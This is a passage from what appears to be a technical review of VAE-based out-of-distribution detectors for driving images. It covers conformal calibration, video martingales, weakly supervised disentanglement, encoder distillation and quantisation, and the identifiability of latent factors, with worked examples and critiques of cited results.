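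*Resultant* (2024) reports a similar problem in a small example. When the data formed several clusters, the codes did too, and the standard normal prior overstated the divergence of familiar inputs. Replacing the prior with the distribution of the training codes reduced the error. *Density-Informed VAE (DiVAE)* (2025) changes the training instead, so that the density of the codes follows that of the data.

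In a larger test, Järve and colleagues fitted a diffusion model to a network's learned representation of images, and the model's density detected OOD inputs as well as the best existing detectors. They acknowledge that any such density still depends on the choice of coordinates. But unlike the KL score, a model fitted to the training codes at least measures how unusual an input's code is relative to them.

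### What conformal calibration guarantees

The corrected p-value controls false alarms on familiar images, whichever score is used. If the new image and the calibration images are independent draws from the same distribution, the new score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. With 2,000 calibration images, the probability of a p-value of 0.05 or less is at most 100/2001, just under 5%.

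The proof assumes only exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the images is equally probable, so the false-alarm rate holds even if the score is poor. A detector that assigned each image a random number would have the same 5% false-alarm rate, but it would detect only 5% of changed images.

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity Shaping for Latent Modeling*, state the same guarantee as a threshold. To accept at least 95% of familiar inputs, they sort the n calibration scores and set the threshold at the score in position ⌈0.95(n + 1)⌉. With 2,000 scores, that is the 1,901st. They point out that calibration alone does not guarantee OOD detection or physical safety.

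As an example, the researchers trained a network to predict the next latent state of a simulated vehicle from its current state and a steering command, using only drives without collisions. Steering varied little near the obstacle in those drives, so the network learned to respond too weakly to steering there. When the researchers changed the steering, the predicted states still resembled the training data. On average, a common score based on the distance to nearby training examples stayed below the 90% threshold for every size of change they tried.

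They also prove that this can happen whenever the network responds less strongly than the real system. Suppose the true next state moves by 1 unit for each unit of steering, but the prediction moves by only 0.2. Suppose also that the prediction is exact at a familiar command, where the score is 0.1 below the threshold, and that the score rises by at most as much as the prediction moves. Changing the steering by 0.5 then moves the prediction by only 0.1, so the error can reach at least 0.4 without an alarm. More calibration data would not help. Yu and colleagues instead add a term to the training objective that encourages the network to respond to steering, and this improved detection in their experiments.

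### Why video frames break the assumption

Consecutive video frames are not exchangeable with a calibration set drawn from many different places and times. If one frame shows an unusual building, the next ten do too, so the p-values in a window tend to be low together.

If p-values are independent, the probability that 20 in a row are at or below 0.05 is about 1 in 10²⁶. But suppose that 5% of familiar driving passes that building, and that those images have the highest scores. In a window filmed entirely beside it, all 20 p-values are at or below 0.05, so ln M is at least 16.3 even though nothing has changed. Cai and Koutsoukos saw a milder case in their tests, when the VAE reconstructed a speed-limit sign poorly and the martingale rose until the car had passed the sign.

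They say that the martingale would keep growing over a long sequence of correlated images even in familiar conditions, so they use a short window. If the camera records much faster than the scene changes, the frames in a window differ mainly by noise, and their order hardly matters. The frames are then exchangeable with each other, but not with the calibration images. Cai and Koutsoukos accept that the p-values may be neither independent nor uniform.

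The settings in the CARLA experiments suggest that the problem occurs in practice. If the p-values were independent and uniform, M would average 1, so ln M could exceed 14 in at most about one window in a million, and an ω of 14 would be far higher than necessary. Ramakrishna and colleagues chose ω and τ from trial runs, so the conformal guarantee does not cover how often the final alarm will be false.

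#### Calibrating on whole recordings

One way to restore the guarantee is to treat each recording as a single example. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026), a study of two-armed robots, computes one statistic for each complete movement and calibrates on those statistics. Time steps within a movement can then depend on each other, as long as the movements are exchangeable. The paper adds that the guarantee does not strictly hold in deployment because of wear, sensor drift and changes in the environment.

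Kaur and colleagues take one random window from each calibration drive. Their 13 drives therefore give only 13 examples, so no p-value can be lower than 1/14, or about 0.07. To get more evidence, their detector computes 20 p-values for each new window and combines them with Fisher's method, a standard way of merging independent p-values. All 20 come from the same window, so they are probably not independent, but in Kaur and colleagues' tests the average false-alarm rate still matched the chosen level.

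They also note that a strict guarantee for a sequence would need a new calibration set for every input. Like most detectors, theirs reuses one set to save time, which could raise the false-alarm rate above the target.

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (2025), a review, shows that a weaker version of the guarantee still holds if the dependence between observations fades quickly enough with time. It also describes methods that weight calibration examples differently, calibrate on blocks of data, or adjust as new observations arrive. These methods were designed for forecasting, and in OOD detection, a calibration that adapts to new data can also adapt to the shift it is meant to help detect.

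*Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) describes a problem with standard conformal martingales, which rank each new score among all earlier ones. After a shift, the changed scores gradually enter the comparison group and start to look normal. Newer versions compare every score with a fixed reference set and subtract a penalty for the uncertainty in that set. The weighted martingales in *WATCH* (2025) are designed to adapt to mild shifts and raise an alarm for severe ones.

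### Results on the CARLA test scenes

Ramakrishna and colleagues tested the complete detector on five scenes of 20 seconds each, with any change taking effect after two seconds:

| Scene | Change | General alarm | Rain alarm (L2) | Brightness alarm (L25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | None | No | No | No |
| Rain | Precipitation from 40% to 60% | Yes | Yes | No |
| Brightness | Brightness from 25% to 60% | Yes | No | Yes |
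| Both | Precipitation from 50% to 75%, brightness from 40% to 60% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| New road | A road segment absent from training | Yes | No | No |

In the plotted runs, the attribution was correct in every scene. The new-road scene is the most informative because it tests whether the rain and brightness alarms stay silent when something else has changed. The test is imperfect because cloudiness also differed, at 50% in that scene and 25% in all the training scenes. The familiar scene has a similar problem, since it used road segment 3, while the description of the training scenes mentions only segments 1 and 2.

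Over 20 runs, the new-road result was much weaker. Ramakrishna and colleagues report a "precision" of 46% for recognising that neither rain nor brightness was responsible. As noted earlier, the paper swaps the formulas for precision and recall, so the figure could mean that the detector correctly identified 46% of the new-road images, if they applied the formula as printed, or that 46% of its alarms were correct, if they used "precision" in its usual sense.

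The comparison methods scored about 1% on the same measure. Each was a pair of networks, one trained on variation in rain and the other on variation in brightness. The method attributes an alarm from either network to that network's factor, so it cannot signal a change in anything else. The β-VAE detector does better here because it has a general alarm in addition to the two specific ones.

#### Speed and memory

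Two kinds of network served as baselines. A reconstruction detector flags images that a VAE rebuilds poorly. Deep-SVDD trains a network to map familiar images close to a single point and scores new images by their distance from it.

| Detector | Time per image | Delay before the alarm | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 74 ms | 12.6 images | 2.49 GB |
| Deep-SVDD, one network | 41 ms | 11 images | 3.2 GB |
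| Deep-SVDD, two networks | 43 ms | 11.2 images | 6.4 GB |
| Reconstruction, one network | 53 ms | 13 images | 3.6 GB |
| Reconstruction, two networks | 57 ms | 12.9 images | 7.2 GB |

The β-VAE detector is the slowest, even though the reconstruction detectors also have to run a decoder. It uses the least memory, and attribution takes another 0.23 GB. Ramakrishna and colleagues project that covering all 38 labels in nuScenes would take about 137 GB with separate reconstruction networks and 11 GB with one β-VAE. That projection assumes one network could provide usable dimensions for all 38 labels, but the experiments tested only two factors at a time.

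The delay of 12.6 images is almost one second. It is close to the 13 images calculated above for the most extreme p-values, so it probably comes mainly from the window and the CUSUM settings. The simulated car travelled half a metre in that time, but a car at 50 kilometres per hour would travel more than 13 metres.

Cai and Koutsoukos tested their original version at higher speeds, with a simulated car approaching a stopped vehicle at 90 to 100 kilometres per hour while the rain gradually increased beyond the training range. With the best settings, the VAE detector caught all 92 changed episodes and raised no false alarms in 108 familiar ones, with an average delay of 18 to 20 images, or just under a second. Cai and Koutsoukos appear to have tuned the settings on the same episodes. Each episode lasts about seven seconds, so having no false alarms in 108 of them is still statistically compatible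 with a rate of about one every four minutes.

#### Real images

On nuImages, Ramakrishna and colleagues used a window of 30 images with ω = 2 and τ = 10. The detector missed only the first 5 of the 70 changed images, which they attribute to the delay from the window. The pedestrian alarm missed the first 9. The traffic alarm stayed off for almost the whole scene. It is unclear whether this was correct, because they first write that traffic was mostly within the training range and later that it was mostly zero, which would count as OOD.

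At two images a second, a 30-image window covers 15 seconds, in which a car at 30 kilometres per hour travels 125 metres. Frames that far apart are unlikely to differ only by noise. The window was also as long as the entire familiar test scene.

### One image, a window or a batch

Cai, Ozdagli and colleagues, in *Inductive Conformal Out-of-distribution Detection based on Adversarial Autoencoders*, distinguish dataset shift, which compares two distributions, from OOD detection, which compares one example with the training distribution. Testing a window of video falls between the two, and each approach suits different changes.

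Detection is fastest from a single image. To make the result more reliable, some detectors draw several random codes for that image and combine the resulting p-values in a martingale. Cai and colleagues compared this with averaging the scores, and the AUROC differed by at most about one percentage point in their experiments. Drawing more codes reduces the effect of the encoder's randomness but adds no new evidence about the operating conditions, because every code comes from the same image.

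The martingale combines evidence across a window of images but ignores their order. If a camera freezes on a familiar image with a p-value of 0.5, the window fills with p-values of 0.5, ln M is −2.1, and no alarm sounds. Kaur and colleagues confirmed that the β-VAE detector performs poorly on frozen video. Their own detector, CODiT, speeds up, shuffles or reverses each 16-frame window and has a network identify which change it made. The network makes more mistakes when the motion is unfamiliar, and CODiT uses those mistakes as its score. CODiT detected frozen video and skidding cars better than the previous best method, and its AUROC for fog was 99.7%. The β-VAE detector remained slightly better for snow, at 97.5% against 96.7%.

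Another approach encodes motion directly. *Compressing VAE-Based Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Embedded Deployment* (2024) describes a detector that uses separate encoders for horizontal and vertical movement between frames and sums their KL divergences.

Ramakrishna and colleagues also use a window to look for sudden changes relative to recent images. They average the KL score over 20 images and feed the average into a cumulative sum (CUSUM) with ω = 0.75, which detected changes in brightness after about 11 images. But this sum grows whenever the average exceeds 0.75, whatever the earlier images looked like, so it measures the level of the score rather than a change in it.

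Detecting a frequency shift requires a batch of images from many separate occasions. In the earlier example, rain rises from 10% of images to 50%. If rainy images always score higher than dry ones, their p-values lie between 0 and 0.1. During any long stretch of rain, ln M for 20 images is then typically about 20, well above ω = 14, so the video detector would raise an alarm even if rain were no more frequent than in training. With 100 images from separate drives, ln M would be about −2 when 10% of images are rainy and about 30 when 50% are.

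A batch can also reveal shifts that produce no small p-values. The mixture martingale grows only when many p-values are small, as Cai and Koutsoukos explain, but a factor that stays unusually close to its average may have only high ones. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test can detect this shift because it measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, wherever the gap occurs.

Such tests need a lot of data, which is why Jacob and Diao consider them unsuitable for urgent alarms. If rain rose only from 10% to 15%, the largest gap would be 0.05, and the test would need about 740 independent images to detect it at the usual 5% significance level. Collecting that many could take hundreds of drives.

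Batches of codes also need a suitable reference for comparison. In *Kullback-Leibler Divergence-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Flow-Based Generative Models*, the VAE codes of every unfamiliar dataset failed a significance test at the 5% level, but the codes of familiar images sometimes also failed. Comparing a new batch with the training codes avoids assuming that familiar codes follow the prior.

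## Using weak labels and smaller networks

Engineers find the β-VAE detector's rain dimension after training it. They can instead choose a dimension in advance and train the network to encode rain in it. This requires some knowledge of the conditions in which the images were taken, but not a rainfall reading for each one. The network also has to be small enough for the computer in a car or robot, which may already be running the driving network.

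### Pairs of images instead of labels

Suppose an engineer records images while driving the same route on two days, at the same hour and in similar traffic, and one of the days is wetter. Nobody measured the rain, but the engineer knows that the two sets of images differ in little besides rain. Training a network with this kind of knowledge is called match pairing. Shu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees*, distinguish "share pairs", which have the same value of one factor but may differ in everything else, from "change pairs", which differ in only one factor. The network does not receive the factor's value in either case.

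Share pairs and change pairs prevent different mistakes. Suppose a code has two dimensions, and we want c₁ to represent rain r and c₂ to represent the type of road t:

| Faulty code | Consequence | Pairs that rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| c₁ = r, c₂ = t + r | Heavy rain can set off the road alarm | Change pairs for rain |
| c₁ = r + t, c₂ = t | A new road can set off the rain alarm | Share pairs for rain |

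Shu and colleagues prove that share pairs and change pairs together guarantee disentanglement of a factor, but neither kind does alone. Either kind alone is also enough if there are pairs for every factor. In practice, one kind often seems to be enough even for a single factor. Across 864 networks trained on the 3D Shapes images, those that avoided one mistake tended to avoid the other, which the researchers attribute to the networks' tendencies rather than to the pairs.

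Two real drives rarely differ in only one condition, but pairs that differ in several can still help. If some pairs differ in rain and traffic, and others in rain and lighting, training on both sets gives the change-pair guarantee for rain, the factor both sets share. This worked in five of the six combinations Shu and colleagues tested. These guarantees all assume that the image determines every factor exactly and that the network reproduces the distribution of training pairs, so they don't extend to conditions outside that distribution.

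Researchers still use this kind of supervision. *Neural operator discovery from heterogeneous trajectories* (2026) groups recordings by the physical system that produced them, so recordings in a group share every factor and differ only in starting conditions.

### Turning the pairs into logical rules

In 2022, Rahiminasab and colleagues applied match pairing to CARLA images with a logic tensor network, a network trained on logical statements that can be partly true. Their training set had four groups of 750 images, covering low and moderate rain on rural roads and on highways. They reserved dimension 3 of a 30-dimensional code for rain and dimension 6 for road type. They call road type "city" because each type came from a different simulated city.

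For each pair of images that differ only in rain, they compute the KL divergence between the two codes and scale it to lie between 0 and 1. Call the result d. The statement "every pair differs" then has the truth value

T = 1 − √(average of (1 − d)²)

Two rules use this value:

- **Adaptation.** The loss is 1 − T in dimension 3, so training pushes the codes for low and moderate rain apart in that dimension.
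- **Isolation.** The loss is T in the other 29 dimensions, so training discourages them from responding to rain.

For example, if two pairs have d = 0.9 and d = 0.7 in dimension 3, T is 0.78 and the adaptation loss is 0.22. Equivalent rules tie road type to dimension 6. The total loss is the average of these four terms and the two usual VAE terms.

The formula, as printed, multiplies the rain losses for rural roads and highways together, since multiplication stands for "and" in this logic. This is a weakness because the product can be small when only one of the losses is small. An adaptation loss of 0.05 on rural roads and 0.9 on highways gives a combined loss of 0.045, so a network could nearly satisfy the rule while ignoring rain on highways. Adding the losses would avoid this.

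The supervision is also less weak than it sounds. Someone who knows which groups differ only in rain and which differ only in road type can sort all four into two rain levels and two road types, without knowing the names of the levels. The rules also cover only rain and road type, so dimension 3 could respond to nightfall, which would then be mistaken for rain.

The adaptation rule produces two clusters of codes in dimension 3, one for each rain level. Rahiminasab and colleagues find the cluster centres with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, and build a mixture of Gaussians around them. An image is OOD for rain if its code has a low probability under this mixture. A second mixture, in dimension 6, does the same for road type.

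### The 2022 comparison

The test images added dry weather, heavy rain and a city. Dry weather counted as OOD because the training images all had some rain. Rahiminasab and colleagues compared their network with the β-VAE method and two methods that learn from pairs of images. The averaging VAE takes images that differ in a few unnamed factors and averages the latent dimensions that differ least. The similarity VAE uses a score for how alike two images are in one factor.

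| Method | Rain: information in top two dimensions (nats) | Road type: information in top two dimensions (nats) | Rain AUROC | Road AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic-constrained VAE | 0.36, 0.01 | 0.69, 0.02 | 98% | 89% |
| β-VAE method | 0.28, 0.28 | 0.16, 0.15 | 70% | 25% |
| Averaging VAE | 0.01, 0.01 | 0.01, 0.01 | About 50% | About 50% |
| Similarity VAE | 0.02, 0.01 | 0.69, 0.38 | About 50% | About 50% |

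A dimension can carry at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats, of information about a factor with two equally common values. Dimension 6 therefore separated the two training road types almost perfectly. The 0.36 nats in dimension 3 is roughly the information in a prediction of the rain level that is correct 90% of the time. The earlier formula gives a mutual information gap of about 0.74 for these figures, compared with 0.0018 for the β-VAE in its original CARLA experiments. However, the figures for dimensions 3 and 6 come from the training images, and the network had already used the grouping of those images.

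The similarity VAE's chosen dimension also contained 0.69 nats of information about road type, but its AUROC for the new city was about 50%. So a dimension can distinguish the familiar values of a factor perfectly and still fail to detect an unfamiliar one.

The comparison put the other methods at a disadvantage. Neither pair-based method was designed for OOD detection. For the β-VAE, Rahiminasab and colleagues searched β values from 2 to 10, which excluded the value of 1.4 that worked best in the original experiments. The procedure then picked dimension 125 for both rain and road type, so it was unlikely to distinguish them.

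The rain test also has a problem. It used 1,296 images from the four training groups and 1,296 from the eight other combinations of rain and city, which the researchers describe as equal numbers of familiar and OOD images. That is true only if the 324 images of the new city in low or moderate rain count as OOD for rain, although their rain is familiar. These images would be a quarter of the OOD set, so an AUROC of 98% would require them to score higher than familiar images at least 92% of the time. The rain alarm would then be reacting to the new city, which isolation should prevent. If the researchers instead labelled those images as familiar, the result is still valid, but their description of the test is wrong.

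### Distilling the encoder

Distillation trains a small network, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher. In December 2025, Rahiminasab and colleagues used it to shrink their detector, with the encoder of the logic-constrained VAE as the teacher. To make a student, they removed the same share of neurons, between 10% and 90%, from every layer and folded the normalisation layers into the layers before them. The latent code kept its 30 dimensions, with rain in dimension 3 and road type (now called "background") in dimension 6.

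The main loss compares the two codes for the same image. If T and S are the teacher's and student's Gaussians in one dimension, the loss is the average over all dimensions of

½[ D_KL(T ‖ S) + D_KL(S ‖ T) ]

The paper calls this the Jensen–Shannon divergence, but that is a different quantity, which compares each distribution with the average of the two. The loss penalizes errors in the student's mean more heavily where the teacher's distribution is narrow. An error of 0.3 adds 4.5 nats in a dimension where both Gaussians have σ = 0.1, but only 0.045 nats where both have σ = 1.

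Two constraints are meant to preserve disentanglement. Both use a measure of how well the student's Gaussian in dimension k predicts a sample a from the teacher's:

I_k(x) = −½[ ln σ_k² + (a_k − μ_k)²/σ_k² ]

Here μ_k and σ_k are the student's, and I_k is the log-density of the teacher's sample, up to a constant. Let x and x′ be two images that differ only in rain.

**Adaptability** requires I₃(x) = I₃(x′). The student must predict the teacher's rain dimension equally well before and after the rain changes.

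**Isolation** requires I₃(x) − I₃(x′) = I_t(x) − I_t(x′), where t is any dimension not reserved for rain. The difference in information between the rain dimension and any other dimension should therefore stay the same when the rain changes.

The constraints are weaker than their names suggest, because a student can satisfy them by predicting the teacher equally badly at each rain level. Suppose the teacher's code in dimension 3 is −1.5 in low rain and 1.5 in moderate rain, and its other dimensions don't respond to rain. A student that outputs a standard normal for every image gives I₃ = −1.125 at both rain levels, so the difference between them is zero, as it is in the other dimensions. This student satisfies both constraints, and only the main loss rules it out. If the teacher's σ is 0.2, that loss is about 20 nats in dimension 3. Preserving the rain dimension therefore depends mostly on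 the main loss, which trains the student to imitate the teacher.

#### Balancing the loss and the constraints

Exact equality is unrealistic for a small network, so Rahiminasab and colleagues allow a margin γ of 0.1 for rain and 0.0001 for background. The training loss is

L = L_D + Σ_f [ λ_A max(L_A − γ_A, 0) + λ_I max(L_I − γ_I, 0) ]

L_D is the main loss, and L_A and L_I measure violations of adaptability and isolation. The sum runs over both factors, each with its own weights λ and margins.

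Training alternates between a primal step, which adjusts the student's parameters to reduce L, and a dual step, which raises each λ in proportion to how far its constraint exceeds the margin. For rain, λ starts at 2 and the step size is 0.05, so an excess of 0.2 raises λ by 0.01 after each batch. The weight on a constraint keeps growing while the student violates it, so nobody has to tune the weights by hand. Because the excess is never negative, the weights can't fall again once the student meets the margin.

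After training, the detector builds a mixture for each factor from the student's codes, as in the 2022 version, and uses it for attribution. An image can be OOD for rain, background, both or neither.

### What a smaller encoder costs

The researchers ran the encoders on the processor of a Jetson Nano, a small computer for robots, and left its graphics chip free for another network.

| | Teacher | Student with half the neurons |
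|---|---|---|
| Rain AUROC | 97% | About 86% |
| Background AUROC | 88% | About 80% |
| Size | 12.4 MB | 4.37 MB |
| Time per image | 131.83 ms | 54.33 ms |

At this size, the student rain detector ranks 14% of image pairs in the wrong order, compared with 3% for the teacher, and for background the share rises from 12% to 20%. Rahiminasab and colleagues write that performance is "preserved", but that word doesn't fit the comparison with the teacher. AUROC is stable only among the students. It drops at the start of compression, which the paper calls a slight decrease, and then changes little until compression removes 70% of the neurons for rain or 50% for background.

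This pattern suggests that much of the loss comes from the change in training method or normalisation rather than from the missing neurons. Training a student with no neurons removed would test this. The experiments also don't include a student trained without the two constraints, so they don't measure how much the constraints help.

Part of the loss may be inherent in distillation. The student is trained only on low and moderate rain, and nothing in training makes its outputs match the teacher's in heavy rain, where the detector needs them to match. The survey *Large Models for Small Devices* (2026) lists distribution drift as a remaining weakness of compact students in general.

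Pruning every layer by the same share may also be a poor choice. *Input-Layer Starvation* (2026) found that a network intrusion detector pruned this way misattributed some types of ordinary traffic, and recommends protecting the first layer. The distilled encoder is a different kind of network and is trained further, but it too depends on correct attribution.

The speed gain is useful because, on this hardware, the student could keep up with the camera from the earlier CARLA experiments, which delivered an image every 77 milliseconds, and the teacher could not. The processing times are averages, though, and the slowest case also matters for a safety system with hard deadlines. The memory saving matters less, since 8 MB is under half a percent of the Jetson Nano's 2 GB.

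### What the Rademacher bounds cover

The paper's title promises "Rademacher guarantees". Rademacher complexity measures how well a class of functions can fit random labels. A class that can fit anything may do well on its training data by chance, so a lower complexity gives a tighter limit on how much worse the results could be on new data. For the main loss, the bound has the form

expected loss ≤ training loss + ζ

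with a stated probability, such as 90%. Similar bounds apply to the adaptability and isolation losses.

The expected loss is an average over new images from the training distribution, so the bounds concern how closely the student imitates the teacher, and how well it meets the constraints, in low and moderate rain on familiar roads. They don't cover the AUROC, heavy rain or a new city. A student could imitate its teacher perfectly on every familiar image and still give images of heavy rain codes similar to those of familiar images.

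The bounds are also too loose to be useful in familiar conditions. The appendix lists values for every quantity in the formula, including 3,000 training images, 1,144,752 parameters and seven layers. Substituting them gives ζ ≈ 10³⁷ for the main loss, which the paper defines so that it cannot exceed 1. Most of ζ's size comes from a term of about 7,200, which is raised to the seventh power because there are seven layers. Rahiminasab and colleagues note that the complexity falls as the number of images grows, but at the rate in the formula it would take more than 10⁷⁷ images to bring ζ below 1.

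### Detecting unfamiliar motion on a small computer

An engineer can also control what a code represents by changing the input. *Improving Variational Autoencoder based Out-of-Distribution Detection for Embedded Real-time Applications* (Feng, Ng and Easwaran, 2021) replaces colour images with optical flow, which estimates how far each part of the picture has moved between frames. Like the motion detector mentioned earlier, its detector has separate encoders for horizontal and vertical movement, with 12 latent dimensions each. Distant buildings and trees barely move, so optical flow removes most of the background before the input reaches the VAE.

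They also changed the prior. Most flow values are close to zero, so a standard normal is far too wide, and they used Gaussians with variances taken from the training data, between 0.005 and 0.075. The KL divergence becomes unstable with such narrow priors because its formula divides by the variance. They replaced it with a Wasserstein distance, which for one dimension is

(μ − μ_p)² + (σ − σ_p)²

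where μ_p and σ_p describe the prior.

Feng and colleagues tested the detector on simulated driving from the Synthia dataset and real driving from nuScenes. The OOD inputs included crashes, cars cutting in and rain. With the standard prior, the AUROC on the Synthia tests was between 98.0% and 99.2%, while the best results for the β-VAE and reconstruction detectors were 81.0% and 79.1%. At a threshold that caught 95% of hazardous motion, only 48% of the alarms were correct. The new distance raised this to 67%, and adding the fitted prior raised it to 83%.

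The motion detector also worked when the researchers trained it on one dataset and tested it on the other. In six of the eight such tests, the β-VAE and reconstruction detectors had AUROCs near or below 50%. Because the motion detector ignores the background, it can't recognise a new type of road from its appearance. Fog hardly changed the flow in the researchers' examples, so they used a separate score for poor visibility, based on reconstruction error and image complexity.

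#### The version that ran on the device

The full detector needs seven consecutive frames and takes about half a second on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. Feng and colleagues therefore deployed a version that uses the flow between two frames. They also quantised it, storing its numbers as 8-bit integers instead of 32-bit decimals, and ran the encoders on a small accelerator chip.

| Detector | Time before and after | Size before and after |
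|---|---|---|
| Motion VAE, two frames | 149.4 ms → 58.3 ms | 8.7 MB → 2.4 MB |
| β-VAE | 230.5 ms → 20.6 ms | 14.3 MB → 3.7 MB |
| Reconstruction VAE | 346.5 ms → 492.0 ms | 101.0 MB → 25.5 MB |

The reconstruction detector became slower because most of its decoder could not run on the accelerator, so data had to move back to the main processor. The β-VAE was the fastest after quantisation. In the motion detector, computing the optical flow takes 31.7 of the 58.3 milliseconds, and quantisation does not speed up that step.

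The paper's main claim, a 42% improvement over earlier methods, applies to the seven-frame detector, not the two-frame version. The researchers trained both on nuScenes and tested them on Synthia's hazardous motion. With each detector again catching 95% of the hazards, 79% of the seven-frame detector's alarms were correct, compared with 37% of the two-frame detector's. Quantisation lowered performance slightly further, but the two-frame detector still had a higher F1 score than its quantised rivals.

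Quantisation doesn't always harm OOD detection. *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable* (2025) tested it on models that process both images and text, and found that OOD detection rose and fell with classification accuracy. For some models, particular settings raised the AUROC slightly. *Large Models for Small Devices* notes that the reductions in model size from distillation and quantisation multiply, because distillation reduces the number of parameters and quantisation reduces the size of each. At 8 bits per parameter, the distilled encoder would take up about 1.1 MB, but its AUROC at that precision is unknown.

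## Whether the learned variables match the real conditions

A detector that attributes an alarm to rain relies on one or a few latent dimensions to represent rain. Within the training conditions, these dimensions should respond to rain and not to brightness or road type. They should also keep responding when the rain is heavier than any in the training data. The first requirement depends on identifiability, which is whether the images contain enough information to recover the generative factors. The second depends on how the encoder extrapolates, and a network that meets the first can still fail it.

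### Two codes for the same images

Suppose that rain r and brightness b vary independently, and that each follows a standard normal distribution. An ideal encoder outputs c₁ = r and c₂ = b. Another encoder turns these axes by 45 degrees:

c₁ = (r + b)/√2

c₂ = (b − r)/√2

The rotated dimensions are also independent and standard normal. If the second model's decoder reverses the rotation before generating the image, the two models produce exactly the same distribution of images, so no amount of training data can show which one has the right axes.

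The difference appears when the conditions change:

| Change | Ideal code moves by | Turned code moves by |
|---|---|---|
| Rain rises by 3 | (3, 0) | (2.12, −2.12) |
| Brightness rises by 3 | (0, 3) | (2.12, 2.12) |
| Both rise by 2.12 | (2.12, 2.12) | (3, 0) |

The turned code still moves a total distance of 3, because 2.12² + 2.12² = 9. A score that uses both dimensions therefore detects the shift equally well, but the per-dimension scores no longer identify which condition changed. The KL score squares each mean, so the average code contributes 2.25 nats in each dimension whether rain or brightness has changed. In the last row, both conditions have changed, but only one turned dimension moves.

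Detection also gets worse if the detector discards dimensions. A detector that uses only c₁ and flags values more than 1.96 from zero has a false-alarm rate of 5%. When rain rises by 3, it flags 85% of the changed images with the ideal code and 56% with the rotated one. In a code with 30 dimensions, a rotation could spread the same shift evenly, at 0.55 per dimension, so any five dimensions would move a combined distance of only 1.22.

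### What images alone cannot settle

The problem also arises beyond rotations and normal distributions. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves that, for two or more independent factors, infinitely many invertible functions make every output depend on every factor while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. So for any model with a disentangled code, another model produces the same images from a completely entangled code. A method that uses only the images can't distinguish the two models.

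This also works without rotational symmetry, for example when the factors are uniformly distributed. We can convert each factor to a normal score, rotate the pair of scores by 45 degrees and convert them back. The new variables are again independent and uniform. If rain is at its 50th percentile and brightness at its 90th, both new variables are at their 82nd percentile.

Locatello and colleagues leave open the possibility that disentanglement works in practice. Their theorem covers arbitrary models and data, but a particular network may be biased toward one code over another. A VAE has such a bias because its encoder outputs a separate Gaussian for each dimension and so can't represent correlated errors.

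Suppose an image determines rain to within a standard deviation of 0.1 and brightness to within 0.5, with independent errors. In the turned code, these errors become correlated, which the encoder cannot represent exactly. Its best approximation worsens the training objective by about 0.96 nats per image with β = 1, so training favours the ideal code. If the image determines both factors equally precisely, this penalty is zero and training favours neither code. The encoder's restriction explains Rolínek and colleagues' finding that VAEs favour particular directions. But those directions depend on how strongly each change affects the pixels, so they may not match the conditions an engineer cares about.

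Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models to see how much such preferences help, using six methods on seven datasets with 50 random starting points for each setting. The starting point and the training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method. They also found no reliable way to identify the well-disentangled models without labels, so an engineer who trains 50 networks without labels may be unable to tell whether any of them is good.

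They also found that most methods made the dimensions of the sampled codes nearly uncorrelated, but the dimensions of the encoder's means remained correlated, and stronger regularisation generally increased that correlation. A detector that fits a density to the means should therefore not treat their dimensions as independent.

*Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) gives conditions under which images alone are enough to learn the real factors. The factors must be independent, at most one can be Gaussian, and their effects on the image must be orthogonal. For rain and brightness, orthogonality means that if we multiply each pixel's change under slightly more rain by its change under slightly more brightness, the products sum to zero across the image. Orthogonality leaves one fixed rotation undetermined, which the non-Gaussian distributions resolve. Rain and brightness probably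 violate orthogonality, because heavy rain also darkens much of the picture.

### Conditions that vary together

Real conditions are rarely independent, since rain often comes with dark skies, and this correlation makes the problem worse. Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020) proved in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* that if the factors are correlated in the training data but the model's prior treats its latent dimensions as independent, the model can match the image distribution exactly only with an entangled code. A disentangled code would make the decoder generate bright, rainy scenes more often than they occur in the data. An entangled code can therefore reach a higher likelihood than a disentangled one, whereas the two can reach the same likelihood when the factors are independent.

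They tested the effect by making object size and viewing angle correlated in the 3D Shapes images, with 180 models for each strength of correlation. Their entanglement score measures how hard it is to separate two factors using the latent dimensions:

| Correlation in training | Size and viewing angle | Median of the other pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Weak | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Medium | 0.26 | 0.09 |
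| Strong | 0.38 | 0.09 |

The effect was much smaller on the two other datasets. The score for the correlated pair rose from 0.11 to 0.17 on dSprites and from 0.16 to 0.20 on MPI3D, which shows objects on a robot arm. When size and angle were strongly correlated in 3D Shapes, the model typically learned one dimension that followed the two as they changed together and another that followed departures from their usual pairing.

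A code like this makes attribution harder, but it can be good at detecting combination shifts. Let rain r and darkness d be standard normal with a correlation of 0.8. The entangled dimensions are then

c₁ = (r + d)/√3.6

c₂ = (r − d)/√0.4

and they are independent and standard normal. Compare a rainy night (r = 1.5, d = 1.5), which is common in training, with a bright, rainy day (r = 1.5, d = −1.5), which is rare. If the encoder's variances are the same for both images, only the squared means affect the comparison, and half their sum is as follows:

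| Image | Disentangled code | Entangled code |
|---|---|---|
| Rainy night | 2.25 | 1.25 |
| Bright, rainy day | 2.25 | 11.25 |

The disentangled code gives both images the same score because each factor is within its usual range, while the entangled code makes the unusual combination stand out.

This assumes that the encoder handles unfamiliar combinations sensibly. Träuble and colleagues found evidence that it can when they tested one strongly entangled model on combinations of size and angle that had zero probability in training. The codes for these new combinations extended the pattern of the training codes in a regular grid, and the decoder reconstructed the images.

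A few labels can remove much of the entanglement. Fitting a linear regression from the two entangled dimensions to the true factors on 100 labelled images reduced the entanglement score from 0.38 to 0.17 for the strong correlation and from 0.26 to 0.10 for the medium one. Using 10,000 labels helped only slightly more. Training on pairs of images that differed in one factor worked better, often giving perfect disentanglement scores, even though the factors were still correlated in those pairs.

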